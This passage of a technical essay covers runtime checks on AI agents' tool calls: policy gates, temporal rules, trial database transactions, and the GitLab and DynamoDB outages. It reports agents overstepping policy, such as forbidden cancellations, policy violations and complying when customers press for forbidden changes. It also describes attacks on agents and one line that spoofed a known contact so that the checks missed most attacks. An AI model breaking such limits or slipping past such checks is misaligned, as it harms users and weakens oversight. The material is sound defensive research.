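With the four gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 50 tasks with five runs each. A repeat with fifteen new runs per task gave almost the same improvement, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of the tasks in all five runs, up from 8%. Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose by five percentage points, which could be due to chance.

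Blocking can raise success because a forbidden cancellation leaves the database in a state the benchmark counts as wrong. If a gate blocks the cancellation, the record stays unchanged and the agent can still give the right answer. In one task, the customer lies to the agent to get a cancellation. The lie doesn't affect the gate, which checks the booking record. Agents with the gates solved this task in all 16 attempts, while those without them solved it at most once in 16.

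The cancellation gate accounted for nearly all of the improvement, and it was the only gate whose removal lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42 blocks. A deterministic check with a mistake in it repeats it every time, and the overall gain would have hidden the problem if nobody had examined each gate separately.

A correct block doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the task. In one task, the same gate kept blocking the agent, which failed all five runs. Part of the benefit may come from the explanation that accompanies a block, since its wording can change what the agent tries next. Reddy and colleagues did not test the effects of the block and the explanation separately, or try emphasizing the rules more in the prompt.

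Their gates let a call through if the gate itself crashes. That avoids false blocks in a benchmark, but it is a poor default for an irreversible action.

A control experiment added gates to eight of the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden changes. Successful runs fell from 40 of 64 to 37, a difference that could be due to chance. An error in the gates caused most of the drop by blocking corrected requests that the tools would have accepted. Duplicating a rule that a tool already enforces correctly adds no protection and can introduce errors.

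The result for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, is less certain. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but with only five runs per task and no repeat of the experiment, the true gain could be anywhere from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The model still attempted at least one change that the gates blocked in 43 of its 250 runs. In three of the tasks where calls were blocked, it did worse with the gates than without them.

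### Do the gates still help newer models?

Newer models have replaced both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, but later studies of the same airline tasks found similar effects. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) found that a gate raised the success rate of a 235-billion-parameter model from 39% to 54%. The gate made no difference to a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy. The benefit therefore depends on how often a model breaks the policy, which can't be predicted from its size alone.

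The main experiment compared a gate with giving the agent correct information. An agent worked through a project step by step, and sometimes the user mentioned a finished step again without asking to repeat it. Without reasoning before each turn, the 235-billion-parameter model completed 38% of the projects without error when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, a direct instruction at each turn to 84%, and a gate that refused wrong steps to 98%. In one run the agent repeated a step after seeing that the checklist marked it as done. When the model reasoned before each turn, the differences were smaller, and the instruction and the gate no longer differed significantly.

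In another benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, the gate relied on a model to judge whether free text meant that a task was due. Enforcing this judgement made the smaller agent perform worse than it did with no help. This fits Ray's distinction between facts that a program can look up and rules that need judgement.

In *Soteria*'s tests, Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS deletion, broke the airline rules 11 times in 50 tasks when it had no guard. The system plans each task in advance and checks every call. In a comparison that isolated the checks, adding them to the planner raised success from 50% to 60% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 38% to 62% for Gemini 3 Flash. Violations necessarily fell to zero, because the same formulas blocked the calls and counted the violations.

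Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, avoided this circularity by counting violations with a separate set of handwritten rules. They used a language model to turn the benchmark's policy documents into gates, then tested them with Gemma 4, an open model with 26 billion parameters. The share of database changes that broke the airline rules fell from 66.3% to 2.6%. The first figure is 36.8% under a looser reading of the policy, in which a customer's single "yes" can cover several changes. Task success rose from 39.2% to 47.6%, which could be chance, but the improvement was clearer when success required solving the same task in two, three or four separate runs.

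In the retail tasks, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% while success barely changed. The retail tools enforce only some of the policy, such as the rule that an order must still be pending, so this result need not conflict with Reddy and colleagues' control. Of Yu and colleagues' 208 retail blocks, 84% occurred because the customer had not confirmed the change.

However, the airline tasks probably overstate the benefit of gates, because in many of them the right response is to leave the record alone, and an agent can succeed by being stopped. When Yu and colleagues gave the airline gates to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, it succeeded in 117 of 250 runs but made only 28 changes to the database, so at least 89 of the successes involved no change. A team whose agents mostly handle legitimate requests should expect a smaller gain in completed work, even if the gates prevent just as many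 violations.

### Rules about order and evidence

Some checks need the history of the session as well as the current data. For example, the runtime can enforce "read the record before changing it" by keeping a list of the records the agent has opened and blocking changes to any others. This check adds almost no overhead, but a record may have changed since the agent read it (the check-use gap).

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system for enforcing richer rules of this type. In one example, an online shop's agent must identify a customer before looking at an order. Before it calls `get_order_details`, the agent must have called `find_user_id_by_email` and found a user, and the database must show that the order exists and belongs to that user. A rule that required only an earlier identification would let one customer see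 another's order. In one test, a customer asked to return a camera, and an agent guarded by a second language model opened the order without identifying her. Under Agent-C, the agent had to look up the customer first.

Agent-C checks each call while the model is still generating it. It translates the rules and the session's history into logic, and a solver determines whether the agent could still continue without breaking a rule after the proposed call. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model write another. With closed models, whose generation it can't control directly, it prompts the model again. Agent-C can also represent rules that require a later action, such as closing a file after opening it. It can't force the agent to close the file, but it marks the session as ending in error if the agent stops without doing so.

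Kamath and colleagues counted a task as successful only if the agent completed it and followed the policy. By that measure, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success on the retail tasks from 76.5% to 80.5%, and GPT-5's from 71.0% to 73.6%. On the airline tasks, the two models gained 1.5 and 4.8 points respectively. Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model that broke the rules much more often, went from 25.5% to 53.3% on the retail tasks. In 17 further retail tasks, the customer pressed the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 29.4% of these without Agent-C and in none with it. However, Agent-C was much slower than a simple lookup, and it increased Qwen3-32B's time per ordinary task from 333 to 480 seconds.

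Every agent followed the formal rules in 100% of tasks, but a formal rule can differ from the policy it represents. The shop's policy allows refunds to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The published rule accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card", so the rule itself doesn't check that the customer already has the card.

The evidence a coding agent should collect depends on the task. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to read a bug report and propose what the agent should look at before it edits code or submits a fix. A typical condition is that the agent must inspect every function that calls the one it wants to change. Ordinary software then finds those functions in the code and drops any condition that it can't link to something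 specific. While the agent works, the software records which files and lines the agent has viewed and which commands it has run, and doesn't count the agent's own statement that it has investigated.

If the agent proposes an edit too early, the runtime holds the edit and lists what is missing. After three holds for the same target, it allows the edit and records which conditions were unmet. Xu and colleagues tested this on the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified. With a simple agent program, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 56.2% to 68.0%, and the stronger MiniMax-M2.5's rose from 75.8% to 80.6%. The gains were similar when the models worked through OpenAI's Codex command-line tool. The agents also used 1.4% to 12.1% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), probably because they wasted less work on bad edits.

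Holding back edits improved results in a smaller test of 100 problems with GPT-5-mini. The full system solved 68, while a version that still told the agent what evidence was missing but did not hold back edits solved 58. Asking the model to review and revise its finished fix slightly lowered the success rate of both models.

The system also caused some failures. With the simple agent program, each model failed nine problems that it had solved without the system. Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the three-hold limit, which eventually let through edits that still lacked evidence. Such a limit is reasonable for code that will be tested and reviewed later, but it would be dangerous for deleting a production database, because the agent's fourth attempt could go through. Meeting the evidence conditions also shows only that the agent viewed the relevant code, which it may still have misunderstood.

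### Specific and generic rules

Writing these checks for each setting takes some work. An alternative is to use a few general rules everywhere, such as "no payment without approval". In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rules would stop harmless work. Their five rules require approval before an agent deletes things, turns off protections, moves money, sends data out, or changes devices or settings. They applied the rules to recorded runs from two benchmarks of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and STAC. AgentDojo also includes harmless runs of everyday tasks such as banking and email. STAC contains only attacks, each built from steps that look innocent on their own.

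The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks by GPT-4o agents in AgentDojo and 71.8% of the attacks in STAC. But they flagged 36 of the 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%) too. In the banking tasks, they flagged 79.2% of the harmless runs. If each false block costs $20 of somebody's time, as in the earlier example, the 29.3% rate adds at least $5.86 to the cost of the average harmless run.

The rules flagged so many harmless runs because none of the AgentDojo runs contained an approval. The user gives one instruction at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so a rule like "no payment without approval" flags every payment, harmful or not. Approval rules make more sense where a user is present. In 1,980 runs from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, Kekatos and colleagues found that the customer had explicitly agreed before a change in 52.5%. Agents that work unattended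 are closer to the AgentDojo case.

More specific rules did better because they used facts that the runs did contain. One rule flagged a payment only if the recipient had never appeared in the account's earlier transactions. Compared with flagging every payment, this rule cut false alarms from 44.0% to 24.0% of harmless banking runs, while detection of successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. For email, flagging only recipients missing from the user's contacts reduced false alarms from 15.2% to 10.9% and detection from 42.5% to 39.2%. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless email runs, but across all the models in AgentDojo, the specific rules removed 75 false alarms in 700 banking runs and 37 in 1,376 email runs.

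The runtime must also check where the evidence that a recipient is known comes from. Kekatos and colleagues added one line to each flagged run that made the attacker's account look like an existing contact, and the specific rules then missed 94 to 99% of the cases they had caught. The added line stopped working when the rules accepted a recipient only from the reply to a lookup the agent had actually made. This restriction also helps with honest mistakes, because an account number that appears only in a message or a summary may be wrong.

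Even a specific rule can block a legitimate task. Yu and colleagues' banking gate allowed payments only to accounts that the user had named or paid before. When one user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the gate refused because the account number appeared only in that file. Across the harmless banking tasks, the gates lowered success from 79.2% to 70.8%. In tasks based on the chat program Slack, broadening a single rule stopped all the remaining attacks but reduced success on harmless tasks from 57.1% to 14.3%. Rules of this kind work well when the user names the target but badly when the agent has to find it by reading.

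### Finding faults in the rules themselves

Writing specific rules by hand is manageable for one policy document. *Soteria* took a few hours per benchmark to produce 24 to 41 formulas, with most of that time spent reading the policy and checking a language model's drafts. It still had to correct some incorrect rules and add missing ones when auditing its results.

Yu and colleagues measured how often a model's draft rules would fail if a runtime enforced them as written. Of 79 drafts for the airline, 37% had a structural fault, as did 13% of 53 drafts for the shop. One draft blocked every tool until the agent had identified the customer, including the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. Other drafts required the customer's approval before the agent could look up a flight's status, and some tested an argument that the tool doesn't have. A stronger model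 made some of the same mistakes, including writing a rule that would have refused every call in the airline tasks.

A short program can find these faults without a model. It needs a list of the tools and their arguments, and a table showing which tools can satisfy each condition. If a rule blocks the only tool that could satisfy it, the program removes that tool from the rule. But Yu and colleagues' program examines one rule at a time, so it can miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

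It also can't detect a rule that works but has the wrong meaning. In a telephone company's policy, the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a rule against sending payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rule over old records of an agent working without gates. In runs where the agent had completed its task, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it would have refused none of 44 tool calls. The fix was to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it for the line restoration tool.

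A replay needs no new test cases and takes almost no compute, because the gates call no model. It can expose a rule that blocks ordinary work before the rule affects anyone. A team could use this method to look for faults like the one in Reddy and colleagues' baggage gate, where 40 of 42 blocks were wrong. A replay can't show what the agent would have done after a block, and a completed task may still contain a bad call that the benchmark didn't detect.

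## Checking a database change before committing it

A check on the tool call can establish that an agent is allowed to delete old records, but it can't show which records the command will remove. To find out, the runtime can run the command in a transaction, which makes the change provisional. The runtime then inspects the result and either keeps the change (`COMMIT`) or discards it (`ROLLBACK`). Other users normally continue to see the old data until the commit.

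### The procedure

Suppose an agent has to delete a website's login sessions that expired more than 30 days ago. The job usually deletes about 12,000 rows, so the team allows between 8,000 and 16,000. The commands below are in SQL, the standard language for databases, as used by PostgreSQL, an open-source database.

```sql
-- 1. Which database is this, and is it a standby copy?
SELECT name, pg_is_in_recovery() FROM environment_marker;

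-- 2. How many rows does the agent's condition select?
SELECT count(*) FROM sessions
WHERE expires_at < now() - interval '30 days';

-- 3. Open a transaction.
BEGIN;

-- 4. Make the change and examine the deleted rows.
WITH gone AS (
  DELETE FROM sessions
  WHERE expires_at < now() - interval '30 days'
  RETURNING expires_at
)
SELECT count(*) AS deleted,
       count(*) FILTER (WHERE
         (expires_at < now() - interval '30 days') IS NOT TRUE
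       ) AS wrong
FROM gone;

-- 5. Is "deleted" between 8,000 and 16,000?
-- 6. Is "wrong" zero, and do the other invariants hold?
-- 7. If both answers are yes:
COMMIT;
-- Otherwise: ROLLBACK;
```

Step 1 reads `environment_marker`, a table that the team adds to every database. Its single row contains a name such as "production" or "staging", which the runtime compares with the environment named in the task. Every copy of a database includes this row. A standby server, which continuously copies the main one, therefore has the same marker, so the query also checks whether the server is a standby. A staging database loaded from production will be marked "production" until the loading script changes the row. All seven steps should use one connection, because software that shares connections may send separate requests to different servers.

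The runtime should take the condition in step 2 from the agent's own `DELETE`. On a very large table, it can stop counting at 16,001 rows, since the exact number no longer matters. The count in step 5 comes from the deletion itself, so it includes any rows that changed after step 2. It leaves out rows that the database deletes from other tables because they depended on the sessions, so the runtime has to count those separately. The lower limit is useful too, because if a routine clean-up deletes nothing, the condition or the database is probably wrong.

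Step 3 is easy to forget. By default, MySQL commits each statement as soon as it succeeds, and a later `ROLLBACK` cannot undo it, according to the MySQL manual page *START TRANSACTION, COMMIT, and ROLLBACK Statements*.

### Too many rows, or the wrong ones

Suppose the agent types a plus sign instead of the minus sign. The condition now selects 1.2 million rows: every session that has already expired and every session that will expire within the next 30 days. Committing the deletion would log out most of the site's users. The command is well formed and targets the right database, and the agent has permission to delete sessions. Step 2 catches the mistake because 1.2 million is far above the limit of 16,000, and the runtime stops without opening a transaction.

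Step 5 would also have caught it, but only after the database had done the work of deleting 1.2 million rows. Meanwhile, any part of the website that tried to update one of those sessions would have had to wait. The count in step 2 avoids both the work and the wait.

Now suppose the agent gets the sign right but tests `last_seen_at`, the time of the user's last visit, instead of `expires_at`. The condition selects 11,800 rows, which is close to the usual number. Most did expire long ago, but 900 belong to people who chose to stay logged in for a year and haven't visited for a month. Both counts pass. But in step 6 `wrong` is 900, so the runtime rolls back the deletion. `IS NOT TRUE` makes the test also count sessions with no expiry date, which a simple comparison would skip.

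This invariant works because the team wrote it from the task definition. If the agent had written both the deletion and the test, it would probably have used `last_seen_at` in both, and `wrong` would have been zero. The test checks only deleted rows, so finding expired sessions that the agent missed requires a second query on the remaining rows.

### Consistency checks and their cost

Other invariants concern the data that remains after the change. Some take far more computation to check than others, mainly because they require reading the whole database rather than only the changed rows.

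| Check | What it can find | Cost | When to run it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared constraints | Duplicate keys, references to missing rows, forbidden values | Usually a small addition to each write | Every action |
| Orphaned-reference query | References to missing rows where nobody declared a constraint | Small for the changed rows if an index exists, otherwise a full scan | Changed rows: every action. Whole table: on a schedule |
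| Control total | Money or stock that appears or disappears | A sum over the affected accounts, or over all of them | Affected accounts: every action. All accounts: on a schedule |
| Checksums between copies | Rows that differ between two copies | A full read of both copies | On a schedule, and before deleting the old copy after a move |
| Structural check | Damaged indexes and tables | A read of the whole index or table, sometimes several times longer | On a schedule |

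Declared constraints are the easiest checks to use because the database applies them to every write, whoever makes it. But a `CHECK` constraint in PostgreSQL can refer only to the row being changed, so it can require a balance to stay above zero but can't require a customer's accounts to add up to a certain amount. Other constraints cover uniqueness and references between tables. None would have prevented either of the bad session deletions, because no constraint requires a valid session to remain in the table.

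The database may also not check some constraints until the commit. The commit can then fail even though step 6 found nothing wrong, and a rehearsal that always ends in a rollback never tests those constraints. *SET CONSTRAINTS*, Arch Linux's copy of a PostgreSQL manual page, explains that the `SET CONSTRAINTS` command can force the checks to run earlier. A privileged user can also turn off some constraints. *Client Connection Defaults*, begriffs' copy of another part of that manual, warns that a setting meant for replication disables all foreign-key checks, which stop a row from referring to a missing row.

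Where nobody declared a foreign key, a query can look for orphans. This one counts orders whose customer doesn't exist:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM orders o
LEFT JOIN customers c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.customer_id IS NOT NULL AND c.id IS NULL;
```

The runtime should compare the number of orphans before and after the change. Old databases often contain some already, so requiring a count of zero would block every deletion in them. When an agent deletes a few customers, the runtime needs to search only for orders belonging to those customers.

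Control totals come from accounting. If an agent moves $100 between two accounts, the sum of the two balances should stay the same. If it adds the money to one account but mistypes the number of the other, the subtraction matches no row. The database reports no error, but the total has risen by $100. A control total can't detect a transfer to the wrong account, because the sum is still unchanged.

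A program can compare two copies of a table by calculating a short checksum for each block of rows in both, then examining only the blocks whose checksums differ. Both copies have to reflect the same moment, or recent writes will show up as errors. This comparison is too slow for everyday actions, but worth doing when an agent has moved a table to a new database and proposes to delete the old one.

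Structural checks matter because all the other queries depend on the database's structure being sound. Databases find rows through indexes, which are sorted lists of values. If an index is out of order, a search can miss existing rows, so a query for references to a file or a customer can return zero when there are some. An operating-system update can cause this by changing the rules for sorting text.

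PostgreSQL's *amcheck* describes a module that looks for such damage. Its lighter function, `bt_index_check`, takes the same lock as an ordinary read, so it suits a live system. The more thorough `bt_index_parent_check` stops other sessions from changing the table while it runs. Either function can also check that every row appears in the index, but this typically makes it take several times longer. This extra check has a small chance of missing an absent row, which PostgreSQL puts at no more than 2% per absent row if about two bytes of memory are available for each row in the table.

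An error from `amcheck` should never be a false alarm, but a clean result can't prove that the data is sound. Crunchy Data's *amcheck* describes a later version that also checks tables and can find inconsistencies that the checksums on individual disk pages can't detect. PostgreSQL has a command-line tool, `pg_amcheck`, for scheduled runs. Before an action, the runtime only has to look up when the last run finished and whether it found any errors.

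### What a trial transaction leaves behind

Some databases commit a trial change automatically when certain commands run. MySQL, for example, commits the open transaction before it runs `ALTER TABLE`, `DROP TABLE` or `TRUNCATE TABLE`, so a later rollback can't undo the command or the changes before it. MariaDB's *SQL statements Causing an Implicit Commit* describes the same behavior as a rule of thumb for commands that change a database's structure. PostgreSQL can roll back most such commands.

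MySQL's list also includes `CHECK TABLE` and `ANALYZE TABLE`, which look harmless. If the runtime deleted the sessions and then ran `CHECK TABLE` as one of its invariants, the check would commit the deletion before the runtime received the result. Inside a trial, the runtime should therefore accept only one data-changing statement from the agent and write its own checks as plain `SELECT` queries. It should also confirm that the tables support transactions, because MySQL has some table types that don't, and it stores changes to them immediately.

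A rollback also doesn't undo emails the application sent or calls it made to another company's service during the trial, because these are outside the transaction. A common solution is to save each message as a row in the same database and have a separate program send it after the commit. If the transaction rolls back, the row disappears and the program never sends the message.

A trial can also block other sessions while its transaction is open. According to PostgreSQL's *Explicit Locking*, a transaction normally keeps its locks until it ends. After a `DELETE`, other sessions can still read the affected rows but can't change them. After `TRUNCATE`, `DROP TABLE` and many forms of `ALTER TABLE`, they can't even read the table. The PostgreSQL documentation advises against keeping a transaction open while waiting for user input. If a change needs human approval, the runtime should record the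 counts, roll back, ask the person, and rerun the whole procedure if they approve. Waiting for a language model to consider the result also prolongs the locks, so the runtime should test the invariants with ordinary code.

Time limits keep a stuck trial from blocking others for long. PostgreSQL has several, and all of them are off by default, as begriffs shows. The runtime can set them at the start of each transaction:

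```sql
SET LOCAL lock_timeout = '2s';
SET LOCAL statement_timeout = '30s';
SET LOCAL idle_in_transaction_session_timeout = '10s';
```

PostgreSQL undoes the trial if any of these three limits is reached. The first cancels a command that has waited two seconds for a lock, the second cancels one that takes more than 30 seconds in total, and the third disconnects a session that has left its transaction idle for ten seconds.

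These checks don't avoid the load of the change, since the database does nearly all the work before the runtime commits it or rolls it back. Rolling back can also be slow, according to MySQL's documentation. A trial of a very large change can therefore cause an outage even if the runtime never commits it. For such changes, the team needs a separate copy of the database or a way to change a few rows first.

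### A backup is evidence only after a restore

Any of these checks can miss something, so the ability to undo a change is itself an invariant to test before making a risky one. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes how GitLab.com, which hosts software projects, discovered during an emergency in January 2017 that it had almost no working way to undo a mistake. A person made the mistake, but an agent with the same access could easily have made it.

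GitLab had a main database server and a standby. Heavy load made the standby fall so far behind that copying stopped. Part of the load came from a background job that was deleting an employee's account and data after a false abuse report. To restart the copying, engineers had to empty the standby's data folder, but the copying tool then hung without a useful message. One engineer suspected leftover files and tried to delete the folder again, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer stopped it a second or two after noticing, but it had already removed about 300 GB.

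Before deleting anything, a script could have compared the server's name with the intended one, or checked whether the database there was a standby. A transaction could not have helped, because the engineer deleted files rather than rows. A marker row alone would not have helped, because the standby is a copy of the main database and would contain the same row.

The engineers then looked for a backup. The online storage folder for the daily backups was empty. The backup program was from PostgreSQL 9.2 and the database was version 9.6, so the program had stopped with an error every time. It sent warnings by email, but the mail server rejected them because they lacked the required authentication. The standby was already empty, and GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for its database servers because it assumed the other backups were enough.

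Most of the data was saved by luck, because an engineer had copied the production database to staging for a load test about six hours earlier. Without that copy, GitLab would have had to use one almost 24 hours old. Moving the data back took around 18 hours because the staging disks were slow. GitLab estimates that it lost at least 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and roughly 700 user accounts. Nobody had tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

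A runtime that receives no warning has almost no evidence that a backup exists. Looking for a recent file of about the expected size takes milliseconds and would have shown that GitLab's backup folder was empty. But even a complete file may fail to load. According to PostgreSQL's documentation, a `CHECK` constraint that improperly depends on other rows can make a restore fail even when the data is consistent, because the rows may load in an order that violates the constraint.

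A stronger test is to restore the backup to a separate server on a schedule. A script can then run the row counts, orphan queries and control totals there without affecting production, and record the date, the age of the newest row and how long the restore took. The duration matters because a restore may work but take too long. GitLab once needed more than a week to restore a disk snapshot. Structural checks on the restored copy are also useful, but only if it came from a disk snapshot. Loading an ordinary database dump builds new indexes, so checking them doesn't test the ones in production.

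A scheduled backup also misses everything written since it ran. When a change deletes only 12,000 sessions, it takes very little work for the runtime to copy those rows to another table in the same transaction, so that it can restore them as they were when deleted.

After the incident, GitLab started work on automated restore tests, hourly snapshots and command prompts that show more clearly which server an engineer is using. It put less emphasis on blocking dangerous commands, arguing that a safer delete command prevents only one of the many ways to lose data. That is a good reason to put recovery first. But a clearer prompt helps only if somebody notices it. GitLab's engineer realised the mistake while the command was still running. An agent may never realise, so its runtime should compare the server names itself.

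### Staging files and messages

Most of an agent's work happens outside databases, but a runtime can treat files and messages in much the same way as database changes. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that groups all the steps of a task into one transaction. The runtime makes file changes in a separate copy, which looks to the agent like the real files, and queues outgoing messages. Before committing, it examines all the changes and messages together, along with a record of the data each came from. It then either copies the changes to the real files and sends the messages, or discards everything.

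One test of Cordon resembles the deletion of 1.2 million sessions. An agent runs a clean-up command that deletes far too many files, but a sandbox would allow it because it stays inside its permitted folder. Cordon collects the deletions in the copy, so it can count them instead of predicting what the command will do. It finds that the number exceeds a limit and discards the deletions before they reach the real folder.

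Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it stopped the harmful effect in all of them. They also tried nine imitations of existing defences on five of the tasks each, and these stopped 14 harmful effects in total. Chen and colleagues designed both the tasks and the imitations, so the comparison probably favours Cordon. Since every task was risky, the test couldn't show how often Cordon blocks harmless actions. On samples from two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon's processing took 22 to 23% of the running time in the risky tasks, excluding time spent waiting for approval.

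The rollback measurements used five scripted failures and no language model, with 15 trials per method. Each trial ran a bad step, undid it, and checked whether the work could continue. The alternatives were commands from Git, the version-control program many coding agents use to undo their work.

| Method | Median time to roll back | Median time for the whole trial | Median differences left | Work could continue |
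|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 178.95 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 100.12 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset | 12.27 ms | 100.38 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 111.47 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

The speed of the rollback is the least important result, because Cordon does much of the work beforehand and its trials took longer overall. A more important result is that the two simplest Git commands never restored a state from which the work could continue, mainly because they leave new, untracked files in place. Adding Git's clean command removes those files, but recovery still failed when the bad step had changed file permissions that Git doesn't record. A team that relies on Git to undo its agents' mistakes should test it on the kinds of damage those agents can do.

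Cordon can hold back only what passes through it. If a plug-in changes something in a way the runtime can't observe, Cordon either refuses to run the plug-in or records that the change is outside its control. The queue also doesn't suit an agent that needs the reply to a message before deciding on its next step.

### One task, several systems

The hardest case is a task that changes several systems that commit separately. Suppose an agent closes a customer's account by deleting rows from the company's database, cancelling a subscription with a payment firm and removing files from online storage. If the payment firm cancels the subscription and the database then fails to commit, the customer has an account but no subscription. Changing the order doesn't solve the problem, because the database may commit first and the payment firm may then refuse the cancellation.

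In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) call for research on how to undo a task that spans several systems, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Every system must return to the same logical point. Each may have a good way to undo its own changes, but no common method covers an arbitrary mix of databases, files and web services. If several agents are working at once, undoing one agent's changes must also leave the others' work intact.

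They propose attaching a task identifier to every request, so that the runtime can find everything the task changed. The runtime would restore an earlier version where a system keeps versions, and run a compensating action where it doesn't. Outside services would also accept tentative writes, which take effect only when the runtime confirms them. In the example, the payment firm would mark the subscription for cancellation, the database would commit, and the runtime would then confirm the cancellation.

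Tentative writes need a time limit, or abandoned ones would pile up. But an agent's task can last for hours, and Mraz and colleagues leave open how a service could expire abandoned writes without cancelling legitimate slow work. The confirmation can also fail after the database has committed, so the runtime has to record it and retry. Most services don't offer tentative writes. Without them, a runtime can run the checks for all the systems before changing any of them, then make the reversible changes, and make the irreversible one last.

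## Keeping a check true until the action takes effect

After a runtime has tested every condition for a task, the facts can change before it acts. This can happen even with a single action on a single record. Security researchers have long studied this gap under the name TOCTOU, short for "time of check to time of use".

### A correct reading that goes out of date

One of the sixteen operations that Zheng and colleagues tested promotes a snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, so that other jobs start using it. The snapshot must first have passed validation. Suppose that events happen in this order:

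| Time | Event | The record afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent reads snapshot s-42 | Validation passed, version 11 |
| 10:00:04 | A validation job finds damaged files and marks the snapshot as failed | Validation failed, version 12 |
| 10:00:09 | The agent's request arrives, and the database promotes the snapshot | Validation failed, promoted |

The agent read the record correctly and the validation job worked correctly, but other jobs are now using a damaged snapshot. If the runtime reads the record again at 10:00:09, it will find the failure and stop. The validation job could still write its result just after this second reading, so a separate check shortens the gap between check and action but doesn't eliminate it.

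An agent may spend seconds or minutes reasoning between reading a record and acting on it, and waiting for a person's approval can add hours.

Some changes between the check and the action don't matter. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a £100 limit that proposes an £80 refund, then waits for approval. The refund is still fine if the customer changes their display name or the limit falls to £90, but the agent must not go ahead if the limit falls to £50 or another worker issues the refund first. All four changes alter a version number, so a check that looks only for changes will stop the harmless refunds as well as the harmful ones.

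### The DynamoDB outage

In October 2025, a stale check took down DynamoDB, Amazon's cloud database service, in its Northern Virginia region. The check was part of ordinary automation, with no AI agent involved. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened.

Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the numeric addresses of machines. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses that each of DynamoDB's names should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that the work continues if one fails. Before it starts, an Enactor checks once that its plan is newer than the last one applied, and then it goes through the names one at a time.

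On the night of October 19, one Enactor passed this check but then ran into unusually long delays. During those delays, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of the newest to every name, then started a clean-up that deletes very old plans. At that moment, the first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional name and replaced the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan, which removed every address for that name.

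New connections to DynamoDB failed from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until the addresses returned between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m. The deletion had also left the records in a state that prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair them by hand. Problems in other Amazon services that depended on DynamoDB lasted until 2:20 p.m.

Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, which Kazuya published as an automatic transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors used a lock to take turns, and one was delayed because it failed to get the lock several times in a row. The lock was a conditional write, which takes effect only if a stated condition is true at that moment. Each batch of DNS changes began by deleting a record that named the lock's holder. If that record had changed, the whole batch failed.

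The lock worked correctly, but the batch checked only that this Enactor held it, not whether the plan was still newer than the one it replaced. Amazon could probably have checked this the same way, by having each batch also delete a record containing the number of the plan it expected to replace. The delayed Enactor's batch would then have failed.

The clean-up also assumed that a very old plan could not be in use. Howard says the designers had considered that an old plan might replace a newer one, which the next update would normally correct, but not that the plan might be old enough for the clean-up to delete. If the deletion itself had required that no name was using the plan, the addresses would not have been lost, even after the first mistake. Amazon turned off the automation worldwide, had a fix ready by October 22 and had installed it in every region by October 28.

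### Five ways to protect the write

The snapshot's record is in a database, which can test a condition and make the change in one step. Three of the five remedies do this with a single statement and differ only in the condition:

```sql
-- 1. Global change counter: has anything changed?
UPDATE snapshots SET promoted = true
WHERE id = 's-42'
  AND (SELECT last_value FROM change_counter) = 90417;

-- 2. Version check: has this record changed?
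UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 's-42' AND version = 11;

-- 3. Condition on the facts: is promotion still allowed?
UPDATE snapshots
SET promoted = true, version = version + 1
WHERE id = 's-42'
  AND validation = 'PASSED'
  AND promoted = false;
```

The first needs a counter that goes up with every write to the database. The runtime records the counter's value when the agent reads the record, and the promotion goes through only if the value hasn't changed. The second does the same for a single record, so changes to other records don't affect it. The third tests the facts that make the promotion safe, whether or not anything has changed. If another process is changing the row, PostgreSQL waits for it to finish, then tests the condition on the updated row.

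A failed condition is easy to overlook because the database reports that the statement succeeded and changed zero rows, instead of returning an error. The tool has to check the row count and report an explicit failure when it is zero, or the agent will believe that it has promoted the snapshot. The failure message should include the current facts, since an agent told only that the version changed is more likely to try the same action again.

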